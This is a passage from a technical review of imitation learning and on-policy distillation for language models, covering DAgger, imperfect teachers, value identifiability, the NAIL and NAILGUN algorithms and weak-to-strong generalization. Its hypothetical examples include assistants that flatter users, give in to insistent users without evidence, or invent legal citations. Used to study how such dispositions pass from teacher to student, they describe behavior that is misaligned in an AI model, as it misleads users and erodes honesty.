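| On-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
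| DAgger-style | 17.0% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 29.8% |

Every imitation method did far better than reinforcement learning, and the gaps among the imitation methods were smaller. With the 4B student, DAgger led on-policy distillation by about 18 of the 466 tasks. Each rate has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so that lead alone would not be convincing, but the methods rank in nearly the same order for both students and both benchmarks. On-policy distillation beat SFT by only half a percentage point with the 4B student and by 2.8 points with the 8B student, so letting the student choose the states is not enough to explain DAgger's results.

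The researchers also used reverse KL to measure how far the 4B student was from the teacher on the student's own states. Under SFT the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. Under the two mixed methods it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Li and colleagues read the rebound as covariate shift, meaning that training on the teacher's states stops helping on the states the student reaches. The classical argument predicts this. But SFT made three passes over only 684 trajectories, so overfitting could also have contributed.

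On-policy distillation had a different weakness, which the researchers call the cold-start problem. An untrained student working alone soon goes wrong, so the teacher ends up scoring attempts that are already failing. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled 4B student resolved 9 percent of the SWE-Gym tasks and 13 percent of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. At the same stage, the DAgger student resolved 12 and 20 percent, and it diverged less from the teacher (about 0.10 against 0.126). The classical argument assumes that the teacher's advice is useful wherever the student ends up, and early in training this was less true for a student working alone. Teachers can also give bad advice in unfamiliar states, which is a separate problem.

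The students failed in somewhat different ways, according to a language model that classified their failed attempts. Syntax or runtime errors appeared in 20.3 percent of the unsuccessful patches submitted by the 4B student trained with SFT, compared with 17.6 percent for on-policy distillation and 15.9 percent for DAgger. The researchers also point to repetitive loops in 44.3 percent of the cases where the distilled student submitted nothing, but this happened on only 1.5 percent of tasks, or about seven attempts, so the figure is weak evidence.

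The methods filtered their data differently, which complicates the comparison between SFT and the others. SFT used only trajectories in which the teacher's code passed the tests, which covered 684 of the 2,338 training tasks, or 29 percent. DAgger and on-policy distillation kept any trajectory that ended in a valid submission, whether or not it solved the task. The DAgger student therefore learned partly from a teacher that was failing, but still did better than the SFT student. Its labels covered many more tasks, which may have outweighed their lower quality. The experiment does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of different states.

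This version of DAgger also stayed close to the teacher, which took every turn in the first round, 80 percent in the second and 60 percent in the last three. At a teacher share of 60 percent, the student's average run of consecutive turns is 1.7, and only about 1 percent of its runs reach six turns. The guarantee of Ross and colleagues does not cover this schedule, because it requires the teacher's share to approach zero. The student mostly practiced continuing after one or two of its own turns, with the teacher soon back in control. Recovery is probably easiest to learn at that stage, because the task has not yet gone far wrong.

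## What an imperfect teacher is, and which of its values should be copied

In the software-agent experiment, automated tests showed which of the teacher's attempts had failed. Few such tests exist for cases where an assistant's helpfulness conflicts with honesty or safety. A developer who wants the student to inherit only the teacher's good conduct must first decide which conduct is good.

### Four kinds of flaw

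Three policies help define the teacher's flaws. The observed teacher is $\pi_T$. The *clean teacher*, $\pi^*$, is the observed teacher without its random slips. The *wanted policy*, $\pi_W$, is the behavior the developer wants from the student.

*Random slips* are chance departures from a good policy. At each step the teacher follows $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from some noise distribution. Here $\pi^*$ equals $\pi_W$. For example, an assistant might nearly always date the Battle of Waterloo to 1815 but occasionally to 1851.

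A *bad disposition* is a difference between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_W$ in states that the teacher often visits. For example, an assistant might praise every business plan that users show it, including hopeless ones. Removing its slips would only make the praise more consistent.

*Incompetence in unfamiliar states* means that $\pi^*$ matches $\pi_W$ in states the teacher normally visits, but not in states where $d_{\pi_T}(s)$ is close to zero. For example, a teacher that never invents legal citations has no practice in withdrawing an invented one. If a student has written half of an invented citation, the teacher may complete it.

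With *privileged information*, the teacher sees something, z, that the student does not, and may act perfectly given what it sees. The best imitation available to the student is an average over the possible values of z:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\pi_T(a\mid s,z)$$

Suppose the teacher is a medical assistant that reads patients' records, prescribes penicillin to the 90 percent who tolerate it, and gives the rest another drug. A student that imitates it without seeing the records learns to prescribe penicillin 90 percent of the time, whether or not the patient is allergic. The developer would want the student to ask about allergies, which the teacher never needs to do.

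### The teacher as it acts, or without its mistakes

A student can be trained to imitate the teacher as it acts, $\pi_T$, or as it would act without its mistakes. The standard losses only train the student to imitate $\pi_T$ itself, because each is lowest when the student copies $\pi_T$ exactly.

If a teacher does something wrong 5 percent of the time in a certain state, a student with the same error rate has a cloning loss of 0.199 nats. A student that errs only 0.1 percent of the time has a higher loss, 0.346, and one that never errs has an infinite loss. Reverse KL penalizes the better-behaved students less, but it is still lowest for the student that matches the teacher. It is zero for that student, 0.046 for the student at 0.1 percent and 0.051 for the one that never errs. Letting the student choose the states changes where training applies this pressure, but the pressure is still toward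 the teacher's error rate.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) tests for this effect in more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models. It compares distilled students with models trained without a teacher and with models distilled from an uninformative teacher, whose output was the same for every class. Where distillation made students significantly more like the teacher, agreement often rose more on the teacher's wrong predictions than on its right ones, even though the loss also included the correct labels. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, since separately trained models already agree on much of what they get right. Models distilled from the uninformative teacher also often gained more accuracy than students of the real one, so a student's improvement does not show that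 knowledge passed from the teacher to the student.

When a teacher's only flaw is random slips, the right target is the teacher without its mistakes. Removing slips does not fix other flaws, such as a tendency to flatter. In states unfamiliar to the teacher, the developer wants what the teacher would do if it understood them. When the teacher has privileged information z, the developer wants the best behavior possible without z. None of these targets appears in the imitation loss, so the developer has to supply them in some other way.

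### A teacher that gives in one time in twenty

Suppose an assistant answers a factual question correctly, and the user insists without evidence that the answer is wrong. In 95 percent of such conversations the assistant keeps its answer, and in 5 percent it gives in.

The assistant's policy may be to always keep to a correct answer, and it slips 5 percent of the time. Or its policy may include some deference to insistent users, which shows up in 5 percent of conversations. If the lapses are slips, the student should never abandon a correct answer under pressure. If they come from a value, the developer has to decide whether to endorse it. Some deference may be reasonable, since users are sometimes right, but it may also be a mild form of a tendency that gets worse when users are angrier or the stakes are higher.

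Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a model that makes the ambiguity precise. Their observed teacher is a mixture of a clean policy and a noise distribution $\nu$:

$$\pi_\eta^*(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

If the student's developer knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$, subtracting the noise recovers the clean teacher. If not, several clean teachers can fit the same observations. In their counterexample, there is one state and the clean teacher always takes action $a^*$, with a slip rate of $\alpha$. Now pick any smaller slip rate $\eta$ and define another clean teacher:

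$$\pi=\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\eta}\,\delta_{a^*}+\frac{\alpha-\eta}{1-\eta}\,\nu$$

Here $\delta_{a^*}$ is the policy that always takes $a^*$. Mixing $\pi$ with noise at rate $\eta$ gives $(1-\alpha)\delta_{a^*}+\alpha\nu$, which is what the original teacher produces. The table applies this to the assistant, and its last row adds a more perverse possibility.

| Reading | Clean teacher keeps to its answer | Slip rate | What a slip does | Observed rate of giving in |
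|---|---|---|---|---|
| All slips | 100% | 5% | Gives in | 5% |
| Part slip, part value | 96.9% | 2% | Gives in | 5% |
| All value | 95% | 0% | – | 5% |
| Wants to give in, usually fails | 0% | 95% | Keeps to its answer | 5% |

All four rows assign the same probability to any given dataset, so a million more conversations would not help distinguish them. The teacher's full token probabilities do not help, because they are the same in every row. On-policy training does not help either, because the teacher would also give the same answers and scores in the student's states.

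Breaking the average down by kind of conversation can help tell the readings apart. Suppose one user in twenty claims to be a doctor, and the assistant gives in to all of these users and to nobody else. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but it is 100 percent in the states that contain the claim. If the clean teacher ever kept to its answer in those states, no slip rate below 100 percent could produce this result, so deferring to users who claim to be doctors must be part of the clean teacher's policy. But if the lapses are spread evenly over all kinds of conversation, all four readings remain possible.

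### Assumptions that recover the clean teacher

Sriraman and colleagues show that three assumptions together remove the ambiguity:

1. The clean teacher is deterministic, so it has one action for each state.
2. The noise is *smooth*, meaning that no single action receives more than a share $\rho$ of the slips.
3. The slip rate is at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$.

The observed teacher then takes the clean action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and any other action with probability at most $\alpha\rho$. The third condition ensures that $1-\alpha > \alpha\rho$, so the clean action is always the teacher's most probable one. An on-policy learner can find it without knowing the noise, in a number of rounds that does not grow with the horizon. Even a teacher that slips on 60 percent of steps satisfies the condition if each wrong action accounts for less than two-thirds of the slips.

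These assumptions are sensible for typing errors, because slips scatter over a large vocabulary and there is usually one correct spelling. Giving in to a user differs because there are only two options, so all the slips may go to one of them. In that case $\rho$ is 1 and the slip rate has to stay below one half. The assistant easily meets that condition, so the theory classifies its lapses as slips. But this classification depends on the first assumption, which rules out a teacher that defers 5 percent of the time on principle, and nothing in the data supports that assumption over its alternative.

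The same reasoning can remove good behavior. If a teacher flatters users in 60 percent of conversations and is honest in 40 percent, its most probable action is flattery, so a student trained to recover this "clean" teacher would flatter users in every conversation.

The assumptions also cause difficulty in long replies. After an assistant has written "You're right, I was mistaken", its most probable next words continue the concession, so under the assumptions, conceding counts as the clean behavior even if the opening words were a slip. A student that reaches the same point would learn to keep conceding. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a related problem for experts whose actions are affected by hidden noise. If the noise can be correlated across all time steps, a learner cannot separate it from what the expert intended without further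 assumptions.

### Preferences and irrationality

AI alignment researchers met this problem earlier, when they hoped to infer human values from human behavior. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagined unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants from this table. Christiano considered it wide open, even for people making simple decisions in a toy world.

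More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfect model of a person reproduces their mistakes, just as a student with zero imitation loss reproduces its teacher's. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and that model determines which parts of the person's behavior the system keeps. Christiano thought that simple error models could work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for running a company or designing a city.

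*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. The paper describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns $R$ into behavior and contains all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner could output that policy whatever the reward. Whatever policy the observer adopts on the agent's behalf, there is a possible reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst choice could.

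The natural reply is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity favors the wrong ones. Once the policy is known, three explanations take very little extra code:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner just outputs the policy.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and its planner is perfectly rational from moment to moment.
- The agent wants to avoid everything it does, and its planner always picks the worst option.

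Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same complexity, with both the wants and the planner reversed. The "usually fails" reading of the assistant is perverse in the same way. A sensible account of a human must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation, which takes a lot of information. This last point is a conjecture with qualitative support, and all the claims about simplicity depend on measuring it in a reasonable programming language.

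Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that someone who only wants to imitate an expert does not need to know the expert's true preferences. In distillation, a student that receives familiar requests can copy an honest teacher without anyone knowing why the teacher is honest. Those reasons matter when the developer wants the student to improve on the teacher, or to act well where the teacher gives no useful example.

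Economists have a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. This reward fits past behavior perfectly but can make wrong predictions when the environment changes. Experiments that change the environment can therefore help identify the true reward.

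Such an experiment is easy to design for the assistant. Many models of choice assume *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. A 5 percent rate of giving in then means that keeping to the answer is worth $\ln 19\approx 2.9$ units more than giving in. If the developer doubles the stakes, the rate should fall to about 0.3 percent. The rate would stay at 5 percent if giving in were a slip unrelated to the stakes, and it might rise if the assistant wanted to please the user and the user cared more. These patterns can distinguish the three explanations only if we already assume that one of them is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann note that when an agent's rationality is unknown, observing it in many environments may not be enough to determine what it wants.

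### Whether a few assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about wants and rationality that observation alone cannot supply. In a later post, *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guessed that a few such assumptions would probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believed.

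*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this in simulation. The demonstrators moved around small grid worlds in search of rewards, and most had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The learner assumed that a demonstrator planned the same way in every world. It also needed either to assume that the demonstrator was close to optimal or to know the true rewards in some of the worlds. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

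| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Same planner everywhere, nothing else | 2.6% |
| Same planner, close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Same planner, rewards known in 7,000 of 8,000 worlds | 89.5% |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Perfectly optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |

One modest assumption raised the result from almost nothing to 86 percent, which is good evidence for the optimistic reply. But the simulated demonstrators planned the same way everywhere, and Shah and colleagues call this a very strong assumption to make about people. It would also be a strong assumption about an assistant that gives in to users on medical questions but not on arithmetic.

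Slightly wrong assumptions can also do a lot of damage. Skalse and Abate studied learners whose assumed rule for how wants lead to behavior differs slightly from the true rule. They call a learner robust if the reward it infers is always within a set distance of the true one. The distance is zero when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. With the correct rule, a learner using either of the two most common models of noisy rationality recovers that order exactly. With a very mildly incorrect rule, the error can be very large. Irrationality can also help a learner, but only if it knows which bias it is dealing with. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), nearly every type of bias could, at some strength, reveal more about an agent's rewards than perfect rationality did.

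Another option is to examine the agent's internal decision procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that is almost certain to win. She calls. If she calls because her cards give her a good chance of winning, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confident manner convinces her that she will probably lose, she wants Bob to win. The action is the same, but the decision procedures differ. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this approach avoids the impossibility result, given an assumption about which internal models count as preferences. A commenter on that post objected that the methods people use to infer each other's preferences are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves.

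This approach is more practical for AI teachers than for people because developers have access to their own models' weights. They would still have to establish that an internal signal that looks like "the user is probably wrong" means that. An easier check is to show the assistant a transcript in which it gave in and ask whether the reply was good. If it rates the reply as bad, that supports the reading that giving in was a slip, provided that its judgments reflect its values better than its actions do, which is a normative assumption.

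Developers who distill a model usually need less than Christiano was asking for, because they can state some of the right values directly instead of deriving them all from the teacher's behavior. For example, they can write a rule that the model should keep to a correct answer unless the user offers a reason to change it. They can then remove the 5 percent of conversations that break this rule, whether or not those were slips. The identifiability problem remains for conflicts that nobody wrote a rule about, where the teacher's behavior is the student's only guide.

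## Random mistakes and how a student can outdo its teacher

A student that learned its teacher's policy without the random mistakes would outperform the teacher. These mistakes can ruin more of the training data in offline imitation, because one mistake in a recorded trajectory can make everything after it useless. In on-policy imitation, the student acts and the teacher only supplies labels, so each of the teacher's mistakes ruins just one label.

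Sriraman and colleagues built a theory on this difference, using their model of a clean policy $\pi^*$ mixed with noise $\nu$ at slip rate $\eta$. They measure the student against the clean policy, which it never observes directly. Most of their theorems assume that the student knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, so those theorems don't address the problem of telling slips from values.

### Why recordings of a noisy teacher lose their value

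If a teacher makes a mistake on 5 percent of steps, only about 0.6 percent of its 100-step trajectories are error-free, because $0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$. A developer who could recognize the error-free trajectories would have to record about 169,000 trajectories to keep 1,000.

A trajectory that contains a slip can still be useful, since a typo in the third line of an answer leaves the rest readable. Slips do the most damage when they lead somewhere uninformative. One of the proofs uses an episode in which two candidate policies take the same action at every step but the last, and any earlier slip leads to a dead end where both behave alike. With 100 steps and a slip rate of 5 percent, the noisy teacher reaches the last step in about one trajectory out of 160. The other 159 contain no evidence about which candidate is the clean teacher. A student acting on either candidate reaches the last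 step every time, and the teacher's label there is right 97.5 percent of the time, because half of its slips at that step pick the right action. One attempt by the student therefore provides about as much evidence as 160 recorded teacher trajectories.

The general results use the squared Hellinger distance, D, between the distributions of trajectories that two policies produce. D is 0 if every trajectory has the same probability under both policies, and 1 if no trajectory is possible under both. If the clean teacher is deterministic and an episode's reward lies between 0 and R, the expected reward of a student at distance D from the clean teacher is at most 4RD below the teacher's.

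In Theorem 6, the offline learner adds the known noise to every candidate policy and selects the candidate whose noisy version makes the n recorded trajectories most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its choice $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$D\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\;\lesssim\;(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $P^\pi$ is the distribution of trajectories when $\pi$ acts. Without slips only the last fraction remains, which is the guarantee for cloning a clean teacher. Slips multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. A cleverer offline method would not help in the worst case, where any such method needs on the order of $\eta\kappa/\big((1-\eta)^{H+1}\varepsilon\big)$ trajectories to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean teacher.

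The number $\kappa$ measures how well the noise can hide rare behavior. Two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ *$\kappa$-dominate* the noise if, for every action that either might take,

$$\nu(a\mid s)\le\kappa\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)+\pi'(a\mid s)\big)$$

For deterministic policies, $\kappa=1$ is always enough. It has to be large when slips often produce an action that the clean teacher takes rarely but on purpose. Suppose one candidate assistant adds a certain warning to one reply in a thousand, the other never does, and half of all slips consist of that warning. Then $\kappa$ is 500. At a slip rate of 5 percent, the warning would appear in 2.6 percent of the first assistant's replies and 2.5 percent of the second's, so it would take a lot of data to tell them apart.

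Theorem 7 covers labels collected in the student's own states:

$$D\big(P^{\pi^*},P^{\hat\pi}\big)\;\lesssim\;\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^2}\;D\big(P^{\hat\pi,\,\pi^*_\eta},\,P^{\hat\pi,\,\hat\pi_\eta}\big)$$

On the right, $P^{\hat\pi,\pi'}$ pairs the states that the student visits with the actions $\pi'$ would take there. The expression compares the noisy teacher's labels with the student's labels after the same noise is added. If the labels agree closely, the student is close to the clean teacher, and the factor does not depend on the horizon. Two policies can produce different trajectories only if they choose different actions in some state along the way, and the labels test for this at every state the student reaches. The student's action determines the next state, so a mistake in a label doesn't change where the student goes next.

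The table compares the two factors, leaving out $1+\eta\kappa$.

| Slip rate | Steps | Trajectories without a slip | Offline factor, $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ | On-policy factor, $(1-\eta)^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 2.8 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | about 24,000 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.6% | 187 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 31 | 0.1% | about 1,580 | 1.56 |

Slips degrade offline data once the slip rate is well above 1/H, or about one slip per episode. Below that, most trajectories contain no slips, and the choice of method matters little.

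If the policies do not dominate the noise, both guarantees weaken. The on-policy factor becomes $\sqrt H/(1-\eta)$ and multiplies the square root of the label distance, so the on-policy guarantee again depends on the horizon $H$. The offline bound still grows exponentially.

### NAIL and NAILGUN

Theorem 7 shows that matching the noisy labels is enough, but not how to do it. Sriraman and colleagues propose an algorithm called NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), which works as follows when the noise is known:

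1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Let the student act for one episode, using the weighted average of the candidates.
3. Ask the noisy teacher for an action at each state the student visited.
4. Add the known noise to each candidate and compute the probability that it would give all H of the teacher's answers. Take the H-th root of that probability and multiply the candidate's weight by it.
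5. Repeat for n rounds, then return the weighted average from one round, picked at random.

Theorem 8 holds for any clean teacher among the candidates and any known noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P^{\pi^*},P^{\hat\pi}\big)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

NAIL's on-policy bound grows linearly with the horizon while the offline bound grows exponentially, but NAIL's is lower only for long episodes. At a slip rate of 5 percent and ignoring constants, the factor in front of the square root is 105 for NAIL and 59 for the offline learner at 100 steps, and 211 and 775 at 200 steps. Some dependence on the horizon is unavoidable when noise can hide rare behavior, because in the worst case any interactive learner needs on the order of $\eta H/\big((1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2\big)$ episodes.

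A second algorithm, NAILGUN, is for the case where the learner knows neither the slip rate nor the noise. It relies on the three assumptions that make a clean teacher identifiable, where $\alpha$ is the upper limit on the slip rate and $\rho$ is the limit on any one action's share of the slips. It differs from NAIL in two steps. In each state, the student takes the action with the most weight behind it instead of sampling from the average. Afterwards, each candidate's weight is multiplied by $r=\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(\alpha\rho)}$ for every label that matches what the candidate would have done. Theorem 9 gives

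$$\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(P^{\pi^*},P^{\hat\pi}\big)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{\big(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\big)^2\,n}$$

which does not depend on the horizon. Whenever the student departs from the clean teacher during an episode, candidates that are wrong somewhere in that episode hold at least half of the weight, and the labels tend to shrink their share. Suppose slips occur on at most 20 percent of steps and spread evenly over seven actions. Then $r$ is about 5.3, and each disagreement with the clean teacher roughly halves a candidate's weight relative to the clean teacher's, on average. With a million candidates, the expected number of episodes in which the student makes any mistake is at most about 53, regardless of how long the episodes are or how many there are.

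### Standard on-policy distillation also fails

Neither algorithm can run on a language model, because each keeps a separate weight for every candidate policy. In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues still labeled the student's states but trained by gradient descent. They also had the student write *greedily*, always taking its most probable token. In standard on-policy distillation, the student draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities. They tested both ways of choosing tokens with forward and reverse KL, and compared all four combinations with behavior cloning.

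The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running sum. The students were one-layer transformers, and the clean teacher was a similar network with perfect accuracy. In the noisy condition, the researchers replaced each sum with a random digit 20 percent of the time and made everything after the first wrong sum random. This noise was deliberately pessimistic. Only 0.3 percent of recorded solutions were entirely correct, and the first error came after about five sums on average.

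The second task was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The student was a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, and it solved 9 percent of the problems before training. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The teacher solved 60 percent of the problems at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it wrote strings of random characters and solved none.

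| Training | Who writes the text | Addition, clean | Addition, noisy | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Teacher | Learned fastest | Failed | Lowest score | 0% |
| Standard, forward KL | Student, sampling | Stayed near chance | Failed | About 40% | 0% |
| Standard, reverse KL | Student, sampling | Learned slowly | Failed | Somewhat below 40% | 0% |
| Greedy, forward KL | Student, greedy | Perfect | Perfect | About 40% | See below |
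| Greedy, reverse KL | Student, greedy | Perfect, but slower | Perfect | Somewhat below 40% | Improved |

With a noisy teacher, both standard versions of on-policy distillation did as badly as cloning, so letting the student choose the states was not enough. A student that samples makes random mistakes, and in the addition task the teacher's feedback is random after any wrong sum. This also explains why the standard forward-KL version stayed near chance even with a clean teacher. Greedy decoding avoids the student's random mistakes, so the teacher's labels stay informative for longer.

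On noisy GSM8K, Sriraman and colleagues report in the main text that only the greedy reverse-KL version worked, but in an appendix that both greedy versions rose above the student's original 9 percent. The gains were small either way. A teacher that scores zero can still help because raising the temperature flattens its probabilities but keeps their order, so for any given text its most probable next token is the same at temperature 4 as at temperature 1.

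Cloning failed at addition because the recordings contained only weak evidence of the right answer. At the last of the 31 steps, the digit that correctly continues from the previous sum appears in about 14.5 percent of the noisy recordings, and each wrong digit in about 14.2 percent. The right answer is still the most common, so cloning could find it with unlimited data, but 3 million examples were not enough.

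Further tests on the addition task support this explanation. Every mixture of forward and reverse KL reached perfect accuracy when the student wrote greedily, so the direction of the divergence mattered less than the text the student trained on. A little randomness in the student's writing did no harm, but more hurt, especially with reverse KL. In some intermediate conditions, noise in the recordings helped cloning, probably because the student saw a wider range of states. An older technique for training robots adds noise to demonstrations for this reason.

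### When the result applies

The student outdoes the teacher here by acting greedily, that is, by always taking its most probable action. The teacher's noise does not change which action is most probable, so the student avoids the teacher's random mistakes, even though the training loss is still lowest when it copies them.

A developer who controls the teacher could often get the same benefit more easily by using greedy decoding. In the addition experiment, a greedy teacher would have produced perfect recordings, and cloning works very well on those. On GSM8K, turning the temperature back down would have been enough. The theory matters more when nobody can remove the noise, as with human demonstrators or a model available only through samples.

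The theorems also assume that the student could learn the clean teacher's policy. This was true for the addition task but probably not for GSM8K, where the student had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters. They also require that the noise either be known or satisfy NAILGUN's three assumptions. If neither is true, greedy training still removes the teacher's rare tendencies and makes its common ones permanent, whether or not those tendencies were random mistakes.

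### Students stronger than their supervisors

Offline students can also outperform a flawed teacher if they start out more capable than it is. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong pretrained models on labels from weaker ones, to simulate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models often did better than their supervisors, an effect the researchers called *weak-to-strong generalization*. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for it in language understanding, reward modeling and reasoning, but notes that students often recover only part of the gap between weak and strong supervision.

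This is compatible with the exponential bound, because a single label is an episode of one step. With a horizon of 1 and a slip rate of 20 percent, the offline factor is about 2. Suppose a supervisor labels requests as harmful or harmless and mislabels a random fifth of them. The right label is still the more common one for every kind of request, so a student that already understands the difference can learn the rule and ignore the errors. If the supervisor instead mislabels every request that mentions chemistry, a capable student can learn that pattern too, and a stronger student may copy it more precisely than a weak one. Whether the student outperforms its supervisor therefore depends on whether the errors are harder to learn than the task.

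It is harder for a student to outdo its teacher on long answers. Standard on-policy distillation from a weaker teacher can make a strong student worse, because it trains the student to match the teacher's whole policy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition before standard distillation and about 50 afterward. Its teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and scored 51.3 after reinforcement learning.

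They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the teacher after that training, $\pi_T$, with the same model before it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The student earns a reward of $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the text it writes and pays a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from its own starting policy $\pi_S$. The best policy under this objective is

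$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_S(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With this method, the same student rose to 63.1. A 4-billion-parameter student that started at 72.5, far above the teacher, rose to 77.6.

The formula can push a student's dispositions past the teacher's. Suppose training raised the teacher's habit of admitting uncertainty from 10 to 30 percent of the relevant cases, and the student already does it in 50 percent. Standard distillation would pull the student down to 30 percent. Transferring the change with $\lambda=1$ multiplies the student's odds by about 3.9, which raises it to 79 percent. If the habit were flattering users, the same numbers would leave the student flattering them far more often than the teacher does. The method moves the student in the same direction that training moved the teacher, but the experiments tested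 this only for mathematics.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula token by token. It adds the difference between two small models' logits to the logits of the student's original version, and uses the result as the teacher. When the two small models were a trained 4-billion-parameter model and its untrained version, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.8 on four mathematics tests, compared with 48.8 for the trained small model. Copying the trained small model directly left the student just below it, at 46.5 with standard on-policy distillation and 45.7 with SFT. On code, the student improved but stayed slightly below its teacher, at 60.9 against 61.5.

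They also tried two untrained models as the pair, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Both were worse at mathematics than the student, scoring 14.9 and 1.7 against its 17.0, but the student still rose to 23.0. The difference between a poor model and a very poor one apparently contains some information about what makes a model better.

Park and colleagues use the teacher's change only to speed up reinforcement learning. Their method, OPRD, needs a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Let $g$ be the update to the student's logits that the verifier's reward calls for, and $d$ the direction in which training moved the teacher's logits. OPRD replaces $g$ with

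$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the boost, usually 0.5. If the update has a component of 2 along the teacher's direction, that component becomes 3. If it has a component of −2, because the reward favors the opposite change, it becomes −3. The teacher cannot push the student anywhere by itself, and when the reward calls for no change, neither does OPRD.

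The researchers compared the methods on AIME 2024, logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and a text-manipulation task. The teachers had 4 billion parameters and the students 8 billion. Each trained student's score is an average over five points during training, which favors methods that learn quickly.

| Model or training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 13.2 |
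| Teacher | 44.0 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (GRPO) | 45.4 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 45.7 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 49.2 |
| OPRD | 60.8 |

Direct-OPD did worse here than standard distillation, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found. The students started far below their teachers, so matching the teacher was still an improvement. Park and colleagues also used the settings from the original papers instead of tuning the competing methods for the new tasks. OPRD did much better than both, but it had a source of information that they lacked. In one run, a teacher that solved 29 percent of the logic puzzles helped a student reach about 88 percent. The verifier makes this possible because it can recognize answers that are better than any the teacher would give.

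Park and colleagues also measured writing style, which is more like a disposition than test scores are. They compared answers on 101 features in five categories, such as connecting words, punctuation and expressions of certainty. A student trained by standard on-policy distillation was closer to the teacher in all five categories, while the OPRD student was closer to a student trained without a teacher. This suggests that a student can gain ability from a teacher without picking up its style, and that standard distillation passes on both. OPRD is much harder to apply to honesty or refusals, because few programs can check whether a reply was honest or a refusal justified.

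### How much of the improvement comes from the teacher

All of these methods assume that the student improves because the teacher's scores are informative. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, tested this assumption with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution from the student for each of 500 mathematics problems and examined the teacher's scores for the final-answer tokens. They called a score noisy if it was negative for a correct answer or positive for an incorrect one.

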